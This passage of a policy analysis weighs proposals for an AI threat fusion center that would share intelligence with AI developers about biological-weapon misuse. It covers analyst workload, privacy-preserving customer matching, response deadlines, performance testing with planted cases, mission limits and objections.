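Companies would screen first, by choosing what looked suspicious. The center's analysts would then compare the reports with secret intelligence. Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly they could fall behind. Suppose five developers each flag 40 accounts a day and an analyst needs two hours to check one:

5 × 40 = 200 accounts a day

200 × 2 hours = 400 hours = 50 analysts working eight-hour days

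If clearances limited the center to 20 analysts, they could check 80 accounts a day. The backlog would grow by 120 accounts each working day, reaching 3,600 after 30 days. The center would have to ask companies to send less, or use uncleared staff or AI for the first check.

The fusion centers and the FBI argued about who could dismiss a suspicious activity report. Before January 6, a DHS team dismissed threats that other divisions were supposed to judge. The AI center could avoid this by letting any screener pass a report upward but requiring a second person to close it. A screener should also tell the company what happened to its report, since police officers valued such feedback and often didn't get it.

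Hersman's ban on logs that identify users protects privacy but makes it harder to see that two companies have the same customer. Companies could partly solve this by scrambling phone numbers and payment details with a shared secret key. The same number would produce the same code at every company, so the center could match codes without seeing names. This would miss a customer who used a new phone each time, and anyone who obtained the key could recover the phone numbers by trying every possible number. None of the proposals includes rules on when the center could ask for a name after finding a match, or whose approval it would need.

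### Who must act, and by when

Hersman would have the center pass on warnings in a crisis, but she does not say which office must respond. IAPS comes closer to specifying a response with its agreed triggers, but the responses it gives as examples, stronger export controls and more investment in automated defenses, would take months to have any effect. They suit the discovery of a new capability much better than an urgent case, such as a customer who may be growing a virus this week.

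Egan and colleagues want playbooks that list the government's powers and say when to alert senior officials. In the summer of 2001, the agencies that worked overseas had such a playbook, but the domestic agencies did not. But a playbook can become outdated. The 2016 national plan for responding to cyber incidents went eight years without a substantial revision.

Every warning from the center should name the office that has to answer it and a person who can reject a poor answer. A deadline alone does not ensure a careful answer. The FBI officer who looked into Nidal Hasan met his deadline with only a few hours of work.

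The deadline for acting on a single suspicious account could be a few hours, because the developer can suspend the account and restore it later if the customer is legitimate, such as a vaccine laboratory. A senior official should decide whether to withdraw a whole model, after hearing the company's side, because withdrawal affects everyone who uses it.

If a developer refused to act, the center could only ask someone else to use their powers. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the White House task force has no authority from Congress, which puts it in much the same position. The Commerce Department showed in June that export controls can take a model offline, but they are a clumsy way to deal with an American suspect.

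### How to tell whether it works

Hersman writes that reorganizing without testing for "real risk reduction" wastes time and money. She recommends exercises in which officials and companies work through imaginary crises, but gives no measure of success. Egan and colleagues would add a formal review after each real incident.

The House committee gave intelligence agencies good advice when it told them to measure results, but it only partly followed that advice itself. It would reward staff for successful missions, but also for writing assessments jointly and serving in other agencies. These activities may well help, but an agency could do both often and still miss an attack. DHS made a similar mistake when it counted its fusion center officers' reports.

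Biological plots are so rare that the center might go ten years without a real one to catch, so counting the plots it caught would be a poor measure of how well it worked. It could test itself sooner by planting fake cases. A small team would create accounts at several companies, place matching traces in an intelligence file and see whether the analysts connected them. If the analysts found 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 56 to 94 percent. The team could also measure how long each stage took.

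Planted cases can include only the tricks their designers have thought of, and they don't show how many innocent customers the center suspects. To estimate that number, the center could fully investigate a random sample of real reports each year, as the FBI could have done with its suspicious activity reports.

### What would keep the mission narrow

Hersman says the center can't do everything and should start by filling one gap, but her plan also calls for it to add topics and members quickly. It would also be under pressure to expand. State fusion centers moved from terrorism to all crimes largely because terrorism was rare and the governors and mayors who paid much of their costs had other problems. Biological misuse of AI is also rare, and Hersman wants companies to share the center's cost and lend it staff. Those companies might soon ask for help with competitors distilling their models,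 which happens much more often than attempts to make a weapon.

NCTC has kept closer to its original subject, mainly because Congress wrote the limits into law. But those limits also excluded threats with no foreign connection, such as those before January 6. An AI center could instead limit itself by the kind of harm, covering anyone, American or foreign, who tries to use AI for a weapon of mass destruction. Congress could also require a vote before the center took on a new subject.

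Hersman relies on NCTC's legal rules to protect Americans' privacy, but officials can loosen such rules, as they did for NCTC in 2012. The House committee insists that any closer connection between intelligence and law enforcement come with rigorous oversight. If companies helped run the center, they would be supervising a body that holds information about their own customers, so it is unclear who would provide that oversight.

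### What states, hospitals and utilities would get

Hersman's proposed center would work with the ISACs and, later, with close allies, but she gives states and hospitals no direct role. That is a serious omission for a center that starts with biology. If a plot succeeded, a hospital might see the first patients, and a state laboratory might be first to identify the disease.

IAPS proposes sending warnings to CISA, to the officials responsible for AI in each federal agency, and to industry. The House committee wants intelligence agencies to share more with fusion centers and with companies in sectors such as water and agriculture. Egan and colleagues want AI companies in the planned AI-ISAC because those companies have little experience with power plants and other critical infrastructure. Trump has said that the task force will consult infrastructure operators, the Associated Press reported,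 but that does not mean it will warn them.

In July 2001 officials briefed the domestic agencies on the terrorist threat but gave them nothing they could pass on. A tear line from the AI center, meaning the part of a restricted report written for wider release, could list the symptoms a hospital should look for, the samples to keep and whom to call. It could leave out which customer asked a model about a virus, because the hospital does not need to know that. The center would have to choose in advance who sends the tear line, perhaps state health departments, because several offices might otherwise send slightly different versions. The proposals leave open whether a governor would have to act on it.

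### The objections

Critics could fairly ask why the government needs another channel when it already has a clearinghouse, a testing group and the NSA's partnerships, and is preparing a reporting system. Horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, is relatively new to AI. Hersman replies that the ISACs handle hacking, while nobody has a standing channel for secret intelligence about AI and biological weapons. She is right about the intelligence, but her reply is weaker on testing. CAISI already leads an interagency group that can use classified material, and CSET describes government work on testing models with classified chemical and biological data. The center could leave testing to them and concentrate on telling companies what the intelligence agencies know.

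Hersman has not published a budget, but according to the notes to the podcast *The Case for the Creation of an AI Threat Fusion Center* (Hersman and Wiley, 2026), the upfront cost would be worth it in the long run. IAPS wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and Egan and colleagues want $59.2 million. These figures give a rough idea of what a technical body costs, not counting secure rooms. The record of the existing fusion centers can't show whether the money would be well spent, because DHS could not say within a billion dollars what it had spent on them and nobody measured the benefits. Sharing costs with companies would help the budget but might also widen the center's mission.

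The objection about secrecy is stronger. CSET argues that even fairly sensitive findings should often be public, because outsiders can then help and too much secrecy creates mistrust abroad. Hersman's answer is to use tear lines and lower a report's classification on a schedule. The record partly supports her. Tear lines can work, but the House committee found that agencies still classify too much 22 years after the 9/11 Commission asked them to write for release. A center would be more likely to change this if it had to issue a public version within a fixed time or explain why it couldn't. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous should stay secret in any case.

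Hersman accepts that clearances will be slow, and her proposal for a small cleared group is realistic. But clearance alone was not enough for the FBI agents in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit, who had no authority to pass on what they read. A cleared employee at an AI company could be in the same position if she knew that a customer was a front for a foreign weapons program but could not tell the colleagues who close accounts. Each secret briefing should come with a sentence she may repeat to those colleagues, even if it only identifies the account to suspend.

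The last objection is that the center would have no power. Hersman would rather have an imperfect body soon than wait for complicated negotiations and new laws. NCTC's history supports starting before Congress acts, because Bush set up its predecessor in 2003 and Congress put NCTC into law the following year. The Information Sharing Environment is a less encouraging precedent, because its program manager could set standards but not run the agencies' systems, and the president did not replace him when he resigned in 2017.
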